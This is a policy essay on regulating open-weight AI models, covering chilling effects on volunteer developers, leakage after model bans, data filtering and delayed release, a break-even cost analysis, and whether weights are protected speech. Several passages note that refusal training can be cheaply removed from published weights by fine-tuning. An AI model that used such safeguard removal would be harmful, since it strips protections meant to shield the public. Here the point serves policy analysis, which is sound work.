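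The final text therefore gave volunteers very little to fear directly, but it left an indirect risk. The original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes that others made from its model. A company such as Meta could reduce that exposure by keeping its weights closed, which would leave volunteers nothing to fine-tune. If the company withheld a model that it could not make reasonably safe, that would be the deterrence the legislature intended. It would be a chill only if the company withheld a model that met the legal standard.

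Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody could observe which would happen. He objected mainly that a test based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

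Some of the bill's most alarming provisions had been removed by August, but a volunteer who had read about them in June might not have known. Developers act on what they believe a law says, so an amendment does not reduce the chilling effect until they hear about it.

### Regulatory risk as a deliberate policy

Officials may sometimes want a chilling effect. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes a possible campaign of purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. It quotes OpenAI strategist Dean Ball's prediction of how this would work: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

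Ball added that the government probably would not want so much risk that the largest cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". He thought there was a happy middle ground. The Decoder presents the remark as a prediction of what the administration would do, though his last comment sounds at least partly approving. Ball works for a company that competes with the makers of these models.

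Ball was talking about firms that use models, presumably ones like banks and insurers, whose regulators can put pressure on them. His remark is not evidence about volunteers, or proof that any firm has backed off. But it describes the mechanism clearly, and it raises a problem for the view that an intended effect cannot be a chill. A law's purpose excuses deterring only what the law forbids, and the bank's use of the model would still be lawful.

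If officials deliberately used fear to deter open-source developers, a developer would find this as hard to challenge in court as informal pressure on a hub. Ball's caution about cloud companies suggests that officials could not easily control how far the fear spread. A small hub may close over a level of risk that would only make a bank hesitate.

### What security researchers say about legal threats

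Security researchers have worked under legal threat for decades, so they are a useful comparison for model developers. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues note that earlier evidence consisted largely of well-known cases in which companies took legal action against individuals. To improve on that evidence, they asked companies for explicit permission to test their products and surveyed researchers about their fears and experiences.

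In December 2016, a US Commerce Department working group published a survey of about 400 researchers. Sixty per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92 per cent said they generally coordinated disclosure in some form, so many evidently did so despite the threat. The survey may understate the problem because it could not reach people who had already left the field out of fear, or overstate it because researchers with a grievance had more reason to answer.

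Interviews give a better idea of how researchers adapt. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that some go through intermediaries and others do not disclose their findings publicly. Their reasons included legal risk, possible harm to third parties and their own reputations. A researcher who keeps an exploit private to protect hospitals would probably have done so under any law. Penney's theory fits these interviews well, because many of the researchers followed norms they had set for themselves.

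### Penney's studies of internet users

Penney has tested chilling effects in two studies of ordinary internet users. In the first, published in 2016, he compared monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. Views fell by nearly 30 per cent, according to press reports at the time. The Mackenzie Institute's *Why Traffic to “Privacy Sensitive” Wikipedia Pages Decreased Post-Snowden* (2016) describes the drop as evidence of a chilling effect associated with government surveillance.

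The study has an advantage over a survey because it measures what people did, and the timing of the fall supports a causal interpretation. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so the result depends on whether traffic to Penney's comparison articles would have responded to the news in the same way. A developer who has spent a month training a model also has more to lose by keeping it private than a reader has by skipping an article.

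In 2017 Penney published a survey that asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Government surveillance and a personal legal notice had the greatest effect on what they said they would do. Some also said they would become more cautious if a friend received such a notice. This is particularly relevant to open-source developers, who often know each other and discuss takedowns online, so one letter to a popular fine-tuner could discourage dozens of others. But the respondents were predicting their behavior without facing a real threat, and the security researchers' survey shows how far stated worry can differ from conduct.

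### Websites after FOSTA

FOSTA, an American law of April 2018, removed part of websites' immunity for what users posted and made it a crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. Sites reacted quickly, according to Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, a report for a group that opposes the law. Craigslist closed its personals section after Congress passed the bill. Reddit began deleting content pre-emptively, and Google removed adult material from users' storage accounts.

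Craigslist is a fairly strong case of cause and effect. It closed its personals section within days of Congress passing FOSTA, before the president had signed the bill, and said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used the section to look for a date were doing nothing unlawful. This is an example of collateral censorship, because the host made the decision, and it doesn't show how many users would have kept quiet on their own.

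Engadget (2018) reports that Switter, a social network for sex workers and others, had more than 55,000 users when Cloudflare, which hosted the site, cut it off for violating its terms of service. This was less than a week after FOSTA took effect. Switter's founder said the only notice was an email from Cloudflare's lawyers. Cloudflare's general counsel criticised FOSTA and said the company had to examine any complaint, but would not confirm what had prompted the decision. A hub could drop a model developer in the same way, citing a contract clause even if the probable reason was a statute.

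The advertising market shows why researchers have to check whether activity has moved rather than stopped. Goldman, in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, summarises a study by Helen Shuxuan Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith of online advertisements for commercial sex. The number of advertisements fell and then recovered, but across more sites, and the recovery seems to have come mainly from offshore sites that American customers could still reach. Someone who had measured only the American sites would have concluded that much of the advertising had stopped when it had moved.

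The study's findings are hard to attribute to FOSTA alone because federal authorities seized Backpage, the best-known site for such advertisements, five days before the president signed the law. They did not need FOSTA to do it, and the loss of the dominant site would have scattered advertisers anyway. The advertisers also had paying customers to follow offshore. A volunteer who gives models away has less reason to move, so a release limit might lead fewer developers to relocate and more to stop publishing.

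### Developers after the Tornado Cash sanctions

The US sanctions on Tornado Cash are a closer parallel because they concerned open-source code. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell who sent money to whom. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, after criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder money. GitHub then removed the main copy of the source code and the accounts of its primary developers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF represented Matthew Green, a computer science professor who wanted to publish the code for teaching and research.

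The Treasury had not explained which of several things called "Tornado Cash" it was sanctioning. EFF (2023) argues that this confusion led even Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to think it had to take down the code, and made many developers fear prosecution for having contributed to it. The Treasury clarified its position after about five weeks. A federal court later dismissed an EFF-supported challenge to the sanctions. EFF reports that the court responded to the complaint about chilling effects by holding that the sanctions did not restrict work on the open-source code unless that work amounted to a transaction.

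The court settled what the law forbade, but not whether developers had been afraid. A developer who stopped contributing in August 2022 because she misread the order was still chilled. EFF does not say how many such people there were, and it had taken a side in the dispute. Dutch police also arrested a Tornado Cash developer two days after the sanctions, and courts in the Netherlands and the United States later convicted two of the people behind the service. Those prosecutions would have frightened other programmers even without the sanctions.

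The best data concern users. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) examined transactions on three blockchains and found a sharp fall in activity that persisted after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In *Regulating decentralized systems*, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) also found a lasting fall in transactions and in the variety of users, but net flows into most of the pools recovered and passed their earlier level. Net flows are deposits minus withdrawals, so they can rise while total activity stays low.

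Neither finding isolates a chilling effect. The sanctions forbade Americans to use the service, so the Treasury intended much of the decline. The failure to recover after March 2025 is more suggestive, since use was lawful again. But people may have found other tools during the two and a half years of sanctions, or worried that the service had too few users left to hide them.

Brownworth and colleagues also studied the operators who process transactions for the network, some of whom refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions. Whether operators cooperated appeared to depend largely on how they saw the government's legal authority and the clarity of the rules. This supports the idea that unclear rules affect behaviour, though the operators are closer to hubs than to developers.

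A simple count of code contributions to Ethereum projects before and after the sanctions would be a misleading measure of the chilling effect, because contributions also rise and fall around technical upgrades. In *Mining a Decade of Event Impacts on Contributor Dynamics in Ethereum*, Vaccargiu, Aufiero and colleagues (2025) analysed about 130,000 code changes in ten major projects and found that developers worked harder before upgrades and contributed less afterwards. They did not study the sanctions, but Ethereum's largest upgrade, the Merge, took place on 15 September 2022, only 38 days after the Treasury announced the sanctions. A 90-day window after the announcement would include more than five weeks of preparation for the Merge and more than seven weeks of the lull that followed, and a researcher could easily mistake that lull for a chilling effect.

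### Iranian developers on GitHub

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) identified 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined GitHub before its restrictions on sanctioned countries. The restrictions on Iran lasted from July 2019 to January 2021, and about 34 per cent of these developers (1,947 people) made no contributions during that time. About 96 per cent of those 1,947 returned after GitHub lifted the restrictions.

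Public repositories remained open to Iranians throughout. Some of the 1,947 may therefore have given up work that GitHub still allowed, perhaps because they feared losing it as others had lost their private projects. Stopping for that reason would be a chilling effect, but others had worked only in private repositories and were locked out. Volunteers also take long breaks for unrelated reasons, and the study does not report how many developers in Greece or Kenya stopped during the same months. Without that comparison, nobody can attribute the whole 34 per cent to the sanctions.

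The reported return rate is probably too high because Fan and colleagues kept only accounts that had contributed something in 2022, which excluded most people who had left for good. Overall Iranian activity also grew during the restrictions. The study shows that many developers will work around a legal obstacle and come back when it disappears, but it cannot show how many never came back.

### Growth in published models

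The strongest evidence against a general chill among model developers is the growth of Hugging Face. The site had about 300,000 models in August 2023, passed one million in late September 2024 and had more than 2.9 million in July 2026. It gained roughly 54,000 models a month up to September 2024, a period that included the whole dispute over SB 1047, and nearly 90,000 a month after that.

The same figures also show that the collection's growth slowed, from tripling every year in the earlier period to about 80 per cent a year in the later one, as American officials began to consider restrictions. This could be cited as evidence of a chill, but the obvious explanation is that a large collection rarely keeps tripling. Neither calculation shows how many models developers would have published without the disputes.

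A serious chilling effect could also be too small to notice in total uploads. Suppose that 800 of the nearly 90,000 models added each month are fine-tunes for lawful cybersecurity work, and that fear makes their developers publish half as many. The loss would be 400 models, less than half a per cent of monthly uploads, but it could matter a great deal to defenders. Many of the other uploads are compressed copies, tests and class exercises, whose makers have little reason to be afraid.

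Most of the growth also came before any law threatened ordinary uploaders. SB 1047 never took effect, and the US government dropped its 2025 plans before developers had to comply with them. The figures show that debate about regulation does not stop most people from publishing, but an enforced limit, with penalties and removals, might have a different effect.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Later that year, its licence for the Llama 3.2 models barred companies and residents there from using the multimodal versions directly. This appears to be a chilling effect, since Meta cited legal uncertainty and released the same weights elsewhere. But Meta was also arguing with European regulators over the use of personal data for training, and withholding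 a popular product gave it leverage. If its training had broken privacy law, Europe's rules would have deterred unlawful conduct, as intended.

### Clear thresholds and protection for volunteers

A numerical threshold helps volunteers most if they can check it without a lawyer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A volunteer who runs eight H100 chips for a week, at the realistic speed assumed earlier, performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 1/1,700 of the threshold, so she can be confident that she is below it.

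An exemption based only on computing power would cover some dangerous changes, because they can take very little of it. The hypothetical model N, for example, contains a lot of information about pathogens but is trained not to discuss them. Someone could remove its refusals with so little computing power that they would be exempt. If regulators had wrongly left N itself off the list, they would be unable to act against the altered copies.

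A safe harbour could deal with this by protecting any volunteer who publishes without charge, names the model she started from, and checks that it is not on the official list. If the agency later decided that her version was covered, she would have to take it down within, say, three days, and would face a penalty only if she refused. At worst she would lose a model, and she would have little reason to worry about the $50,000 legal bill. The safe harbour should not protect anyone who knowingly publishes a dangerous version to evade the limit.

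As with a published list, some covered models would stay available until the agency noticed them. If a model could help start an epidemic, the agency would have to rely on controlling the base model, and a safe harbour for derivatives would be hard to defend.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for software but exempts free and open-source programs supplied outside any commercial activity, after developers objected that an earlier draft would expose volunteers to liability. Volunteers still need to know what counts as commercial, particularly if they accept donations. Legal protection for security research is less consistent. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists only four EU countries that protect it by law: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal.

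A statutory safe harbour for volunteers would achieve little if hubs could cancel it in their terms of service. The law would also have to stop hubs from passing their penalties on to protected volunteers. It should protect hubs too if they host volunteers' models in good faith, because otherwise they would refuse to host them.

The Tornado Cash case suggests that timing matters, since the Treasury's explanation came too late to stop GitHub from removing the code. An agency could publish worked examples on the day a limit took effect, covering common cases such as compression and merging. It could also promise to answer developers' questions within two weeks and treat a missed deadline as permission. If Penney is right that people mostly follow their peers, some developers would still be cautious, at least until they saw well-known developers publishing without trouble.

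### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could measure a chilling effect by combining upload records with an experiment. Starting at least a year before the limit took effect, they would follow volunteers who publish lawful models close to the boundary, such as cybersecurity fine-tunes of unlisted models. They would compare these volunteers with similar developers in countries where the limit does not apply.

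Suppose American volunteers publish 1,000 such models a month before the limit and 700 afterwards, while the comparison group goes from 1,000 to 900. About 100 of the 300 missing models would probably have disappeared anyway, which leaves a loss of 200. The researchers then search other hubs for the missing developers and find that 80 of the 200 models have moved there. The remaining 120 reflect some mixture of fear, compliance cost and removal by the hub, and the hub's records would show which models it removed.

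An experiment could separate the effect of fear from the burden of compliance. The agency would choose 4,000 volunteers whose planned models were clearly not covered by the limit and send a random half a short letter confirming this. The letter would not change the law or shorten any form, so if 66 per cent of recipients published within six months, compared with 60 per cent of the others, that would be evidence that uncertainty about the law had been holding some people back. The margin of error for the difference would be about 3 percentage points.

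The letter might itself alarm people, since Penney's respondents reacted strongly to personal legal notices. To measure that alarm, a third group could receive a letter that described the limit without confirming anyone's status. Developers would also tell each other what they had learned, which would reassure some who got no letter and make the letter's measured effect too small. Foreign developers who upload to American hubs might be afraid too, so comparing countries could understate the chill.

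Upload counts would still miss volunteers who kept publishing but made their models more likely to refuse requests. To find them, the researchers could ask models published before and after the limit the same harmless questions about security and medicine, and count the refusals. Most of this work is easy because hubs already publish the dates and descriptions of uploads. But deleted models and accounts often leave no public trace, so someone has to start saving records before the limit is announced.

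## Whether enforcement achieves enough to justify the costs

Wrongful removals, identity checks and frightened volunteers might be acceptable if enforcement through hubs, clouds and chipmakers prevented enough harm. Lawyers call this weighing a test of proportionality, and here it involves three questions. Does enforcement reduce the harm? Would a milder measure reduce it as much? Is the reduction worth what lawful users lose?

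The benefits of enforcement, like its costs, are measured against a baseline in which willing developers already obey the release limit, so they include only the harm prevented beyond what voluntary compliance prevents.

### What happened when Civitai banned models

Leakage is the share of would-be users who still obtain a restricted model by another route. If 1,000 people want a banned model and 600 find a copy elsewhere, leakage is 60 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured this for a banned model. The available studies count the models that survived a ban, but one surviving model may serve everyone who wanted it or nobody.

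Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its rules in May 2025. Volunteers organised to save them, and 404 Media traced more than 5,000, about a tenth, to Hugging Face. The true share may be higher, because the count includes only the copies 404 Media could trace. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, so the surviving models could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. But someone who wants fake pictures of one woman has little use for a model of another, so the ban may have done a lot of good for the women whose models disappeared.

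Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) took a broader measurement in *Monet*, searching eight sites for image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes. They found 23,947, of which 8,318 were listed on a single archive that gathers models from other sites. Civitai had already removed 997 of those 8,318, about 12 per cent, but people could still get them through the archive.

That 12 per cent is a share of the archive's harmful models, not of the models Civitai banned. If Civitai had banned 1,000 such models, the 997 still available would mean that the ban had failed almost completely, but if it had banned 50,000, they would be about 2 per cent of the banned models.

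Wang and colleagues also define "harmful" broadly, as anything that at least one of seven large sites prohibits or restricts. They included 38 per cent of the models at least partly for copying characters or other intellectual property. They searched by keyword and judged models by their descriptions, so they probably missed models whose makers were more discreet.

The timing suggests people react quickly to a new rule. Civitai tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025, and the next day the archive added a large batch of harmful models from Civitai. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

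But Civitai acted alone, which probably made leakage worse. Many of the archive's entries led to files stored on Hugging Face, another hub subject to American law, and only 424 accounts had uploaded the files that the researchers traced there. A duty binding both companies could have removed most of those copies.

Experience with film and music piracy supports this. After British courts ordered internet providers to block one leading piracy site in 2012, its users largely moved to other piracy sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 did reduce piracy, according to research by Brett Danaher and colleagues.

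### Friction, file size and foreign weights

MacCarthy's reply to the leakage objection is that most people won't go looking in the darker parts of the internet. The Civitai case gives this some support. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not bring up the rescued models, so a casual visitor who didn't know the archive existed was unlikely to find them. A teenager acting on a whim might give up after a failed search, though a determined stalker probably would not.

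Size is a second obstacle, and the image-model evidence barely covers it, because about 95 per cent of the models Wang and colleagues found were small adapter files, not complete models. If an adapter takes up 0.15 gigabytes and sending data costs 5 cents a gigabyte, supplying 10,000 people costs about $75. Supplying the same number with the 400-gigabyte language model from the earlier examples would cost $200,000. Few hobbyists would pay that, and few downloaders would own a machine that could run the model. Many would depend on a cloud company to run it for them, and such a company could easily obey a ban.

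Large models therefore probably leak less than small ones, but the best-documented harm comes from small models. According to the US government's 2024 study of open weights, people make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults with models far smaller than those the study examined. A limit on the largest models would be easier to enforce, but it would mostly address harms that have not yet occurred.

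A model's size also does little to stop a capable group, which needs only one copy and one rented server. A copy is easy to find if the model was popular before the ban. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. If one download in 10,000 left a copy with someone willing to share it, a single month would create about 300 new sources. Enforcement works much better if it starts before the first upload.

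That upload may not happen on an American hub. Suppose 40 per cent of would-be misusers depend on services within reach of American law, and enforcement stops half of them. That is 20 per cent of all would-be misusers, so leakage, the share who still get the model, is 80 per cent. If other countries enforced the same list equally well, leakage would fall to 50 per cent.

American companies control some of the access to foreign models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models. An order to OpenRouter and the clouds behind it would affect many people, but nearly all of them are presumably lawful customers. The figure also excludes anyone who runs the weights privately, as a careful criminal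 would.

China's proposed export controls could reduce leakage at the source, but only for models that Beijing chose to hold back, and they would not recall anything already published. Beijing might restrict a model for its commercial value and leave a more dangerous one alone. Thorbecke expects that a real cut-off would also hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world that rely on Chinese models.

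### Milder measures

A legislature could put duties on developers alone. MacCarthy wants companies to reduce the foreseeable risks of their models to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Such a law would not require hubs to judge uploads or clouds to check customers' identities. The law would work fairly well against Meta, which has offices and revenue in the United States, but poorly against a foreign laboratory or an anonymous volunteer.

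Developers can also try to build safeguards into the weights. Refusals are easy to train away. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising because it keeps the model from learning the material. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

How well filtering training data works depends on the subject. It has substantially reduced what some models know about biological threats, but another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss. It does little about general tendencies such as toxic language. It is an open question whether filtering could remove hacking skills without also removing the skills for defending a network. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make that training too burdensome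 for most people.

Delaying release works better against hacking. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a stronger model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers with an equal model can do great damage before anyone has finished patching. Suppose defenders get a new model six months early, use it to find flaws in common software, and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. One flaw in eight is left when the developer publishes the weights. A permanent ban might also keep attackers from using the model to exploit those remaining flaws, but lawful users would never get the model.

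Delays may be limited to about six months, since the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones in 2026. A delay that short would achieve much less in biology, where defences take years to develop. A developer can still learn something from a staged release, in which it offers limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish.

Unlike the other measures, defensive preparation works no matter who published the model. Software companies can patch flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check what customers order. Stout wants open and closed models to coexist so that defensive tools spread widely. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the American debate overrates chip restrictions and neglects cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. But a service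 can't monitor what someone does with a model at home, and a small hospital may take years to replace vulnerable machines.

If a developer cooperates, a mix of filtering, delay and defence may work nearly as well as enforcement and affect other people's models far less. The argument for enforcement is strongest when a developer outside the law's reach publishes a model that has failed a safety test and poses a danger that defences cannot quickly reduce. The obvious example is a model that helps people make a pathogen, and in that case a single leaked copy could be enough to cause the harm.

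### The 2024 recommendation to monitor, and what followed

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about their risks and be ready to act. The agency thought the existing evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

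According to NTIA's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, but they could also slow safety research and drive investment abroad. The risks would persist if other countries kept publishing comparable models. The chapter also considers monitoring, which would let the government target specific dangers but would need expensive expertise and could burden small companies with requests for information.

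Monitoring is also weak because a published model cannot be withdrawn once a test finds it dangerous. The government would have to test closed models too, as an early warning. If the best closed model crossed a danger threshold in January, officials could expect an open model to cross it between May and August, and would have until then to prepare.

Later federal policy has also left published weights alone. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule exempted them because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. The Trump administration's August 2026 testing framework asks only developers of the most capable closed American models to submit them before release, according to unnamed sources cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The sources added that open models might face review later if their abilities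 jumped. By November officials were weighing the disclosure duty for companies that use Chinese models but had not restricted or punished the Chinese companies that make them, Reuters reported.

Some of the latest proposals call for competing with Chinese weights instead of blocking them. A report by two House committees in November 2026 recommended developing American open models. Uren considers this its best idea, since companies told the committees that they chose Chinese models for price, performance and flexibility. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. That could reduce dependence on China. It would not stop a criminal from using a more dangerous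 Chinese model, but a ban on that model would hurt other users less, because they could switch to an American one.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of a covered model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If 80 per cent of would-be misusers still get the model, enforcement prevents at most $20 million of that harm each year.

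In general, if p is the yearly chance of the disaster, H the harm it would do and L the leakage, enforcement averts at most p × H × (1 − L) of expected harm a year. It breaks even when this equals C, the yearly cost of enforcement to lawful users and intermediaries. If C were $50 million, enforcement in the example would cost more than the harm it averted. It would break even if leakage fell to 50 per cent, or if the disaster would do $250 billion of harm.

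| Assumption changed | Expected harm a year | Most that enforcement averts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $100 million | $20 million |
| Leakage of 20% | $100 million | $80 million |
| Leakage of 98% | $100 million | $2 million |
| A disaster costing $1 billion | $1 million | $200,000 |
| A disaster costing $1 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| A yearly chance of 0.001% | $1 million | $200,000 |

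Cutting leakage from 80 to 20 per cent would be a remarkable achievement, but it would only quadruple the benefit of enforcement. Raising the assumed harm from a disaster from $1 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the benefit by a thousand, and informed people could disagree by that much about either the harm or its probability. Those two assumptions therefore usually determine whether enforcement justifies its costs. Leakage becomes the deciding factor when it is nearly total, since at 98 per cent even the trillion-dollar disaster would justify spending only $20 million a year.

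The cost varies almost as widely with the rule's design. In the earlier screening example, checking all 3 million models on a hub could destroy about $300 million of lawful value a year, while checking the 5,000 largest would destroy less than $500,000. A benefit of $20 million would justify only the narrower check.

Milder measures also leave less harm for enforcement to prevent. If filtering halved the yearly chance of the disaster and better preparation cut the damage to $60 billion, the expected harm would fall to $30 million a year. With 80 per cent leakage, enforcement would avert at most $6 million of that. Comparing enforcement with doing nothing would make it look more than three times as useful as it would be with those measures in place.

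The formula gives a maximum partly because it treats all misusers as equally dangerous. Suppose ten skilled misusers out of 1,000 account for 90 per cent of the risk. If enforcement stops 200 of the other 990 and none of the ten, leakage is still 80 per cent, but enforcement averts only about $2 million a year. Some of the 200 might also turn to an uncovered model that is nearly as good.

Other omissions from the example favour enforcement. Enforcement may delay misusers it can't stop, which gives defenders time. Many people would also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure their houses. The example also leaves out frequent smaller harms by casual users, such as fake sexual images, which enforcement is more likely to prevent by making models harder to obtain.

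Nobody has a good monetary estimate of the privacy people would lose to enforcement or the power a few gatekeepers would gain. A cost-benefit calculation can show that a proposal fails even on its supporters' own estimates, but it can't settle a disagreement about whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts may face similar questions about proportionality if publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. Under the strictest test, a law that restricts speech survives only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. Heavy leakage would make it hard for the government to show that the law achieved its purpose, and judges would ask why filtering or delay was not enough. If publishing weights is not speech, the government needs only a rational basis for the limit.

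The usual precedent is a court case about encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts.

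Even a binding ruling would not have settled the status of weights, because Bernstein had written source code, which programmers read to learn how a method works. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

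An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to be treated as pure speech and get the strictest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a third position. It denies that a chatbot's answers are really communications from one human to another, but accepts that some laws about AI systems and their weights could still be unconstitutional.

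Model weights could be protected as expression even though people cannot read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, and a song is plainly expression. But a musician chooses what the listener will hear, while the developer of a general-purpose model has little idea what it will write next. A volunteer who trains a small model to argue for her political views may therefore have a better claim to protection than a company that publishes a general-purpose model. Because a court could protect some weights and not others, a single rule for all of them would be risky.

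### What a licensing system could offer

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that governments build free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights before the legal status of weights is settled. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. But the Supreme Court has set conditions under which some licensing systems can be constitutional.

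The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to either approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period. It also required a prompt judicial decision and made the censor prove that the film was unprotected. Later cases added that officials need clear standards, so they can't refuse a licence just because they dislike the applicant. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if it has procedural safeguards of this kind.

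A narrow standard for weights might cover only models that score above a published mark on a named test of how much they help with biological weapons. The agency could have 14 days to decide and 3 more to ask a court to confirm a refusal, and the court could have 30 days to rule. The developer would wait at most 47 days, about a quarter of the usual six months between Moonshot's major releases. Hubs would keep the file offline during that time but would not have to judge it. A fine-tuned model that was not near the mark would not need a licence, since otherwise tens of thousands of volunteers a month would have to apply for one.

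Enforcing limits quickly would be difficult, since a judge might have to weigh secret evidence about pathogens within a month. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old one. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise thinks that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI.

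The government's dealings with closed models in 2026 had few of these safeguards. SAN reports that officials approved customers one by one for the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer argues that the June order against Anthropic in effect created a licensing system. It accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls that decision entirely arbitrary. In October the administration still had not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If officials extended that practice to open weights, a court reviewing a refusal would have no published standard to check it against.
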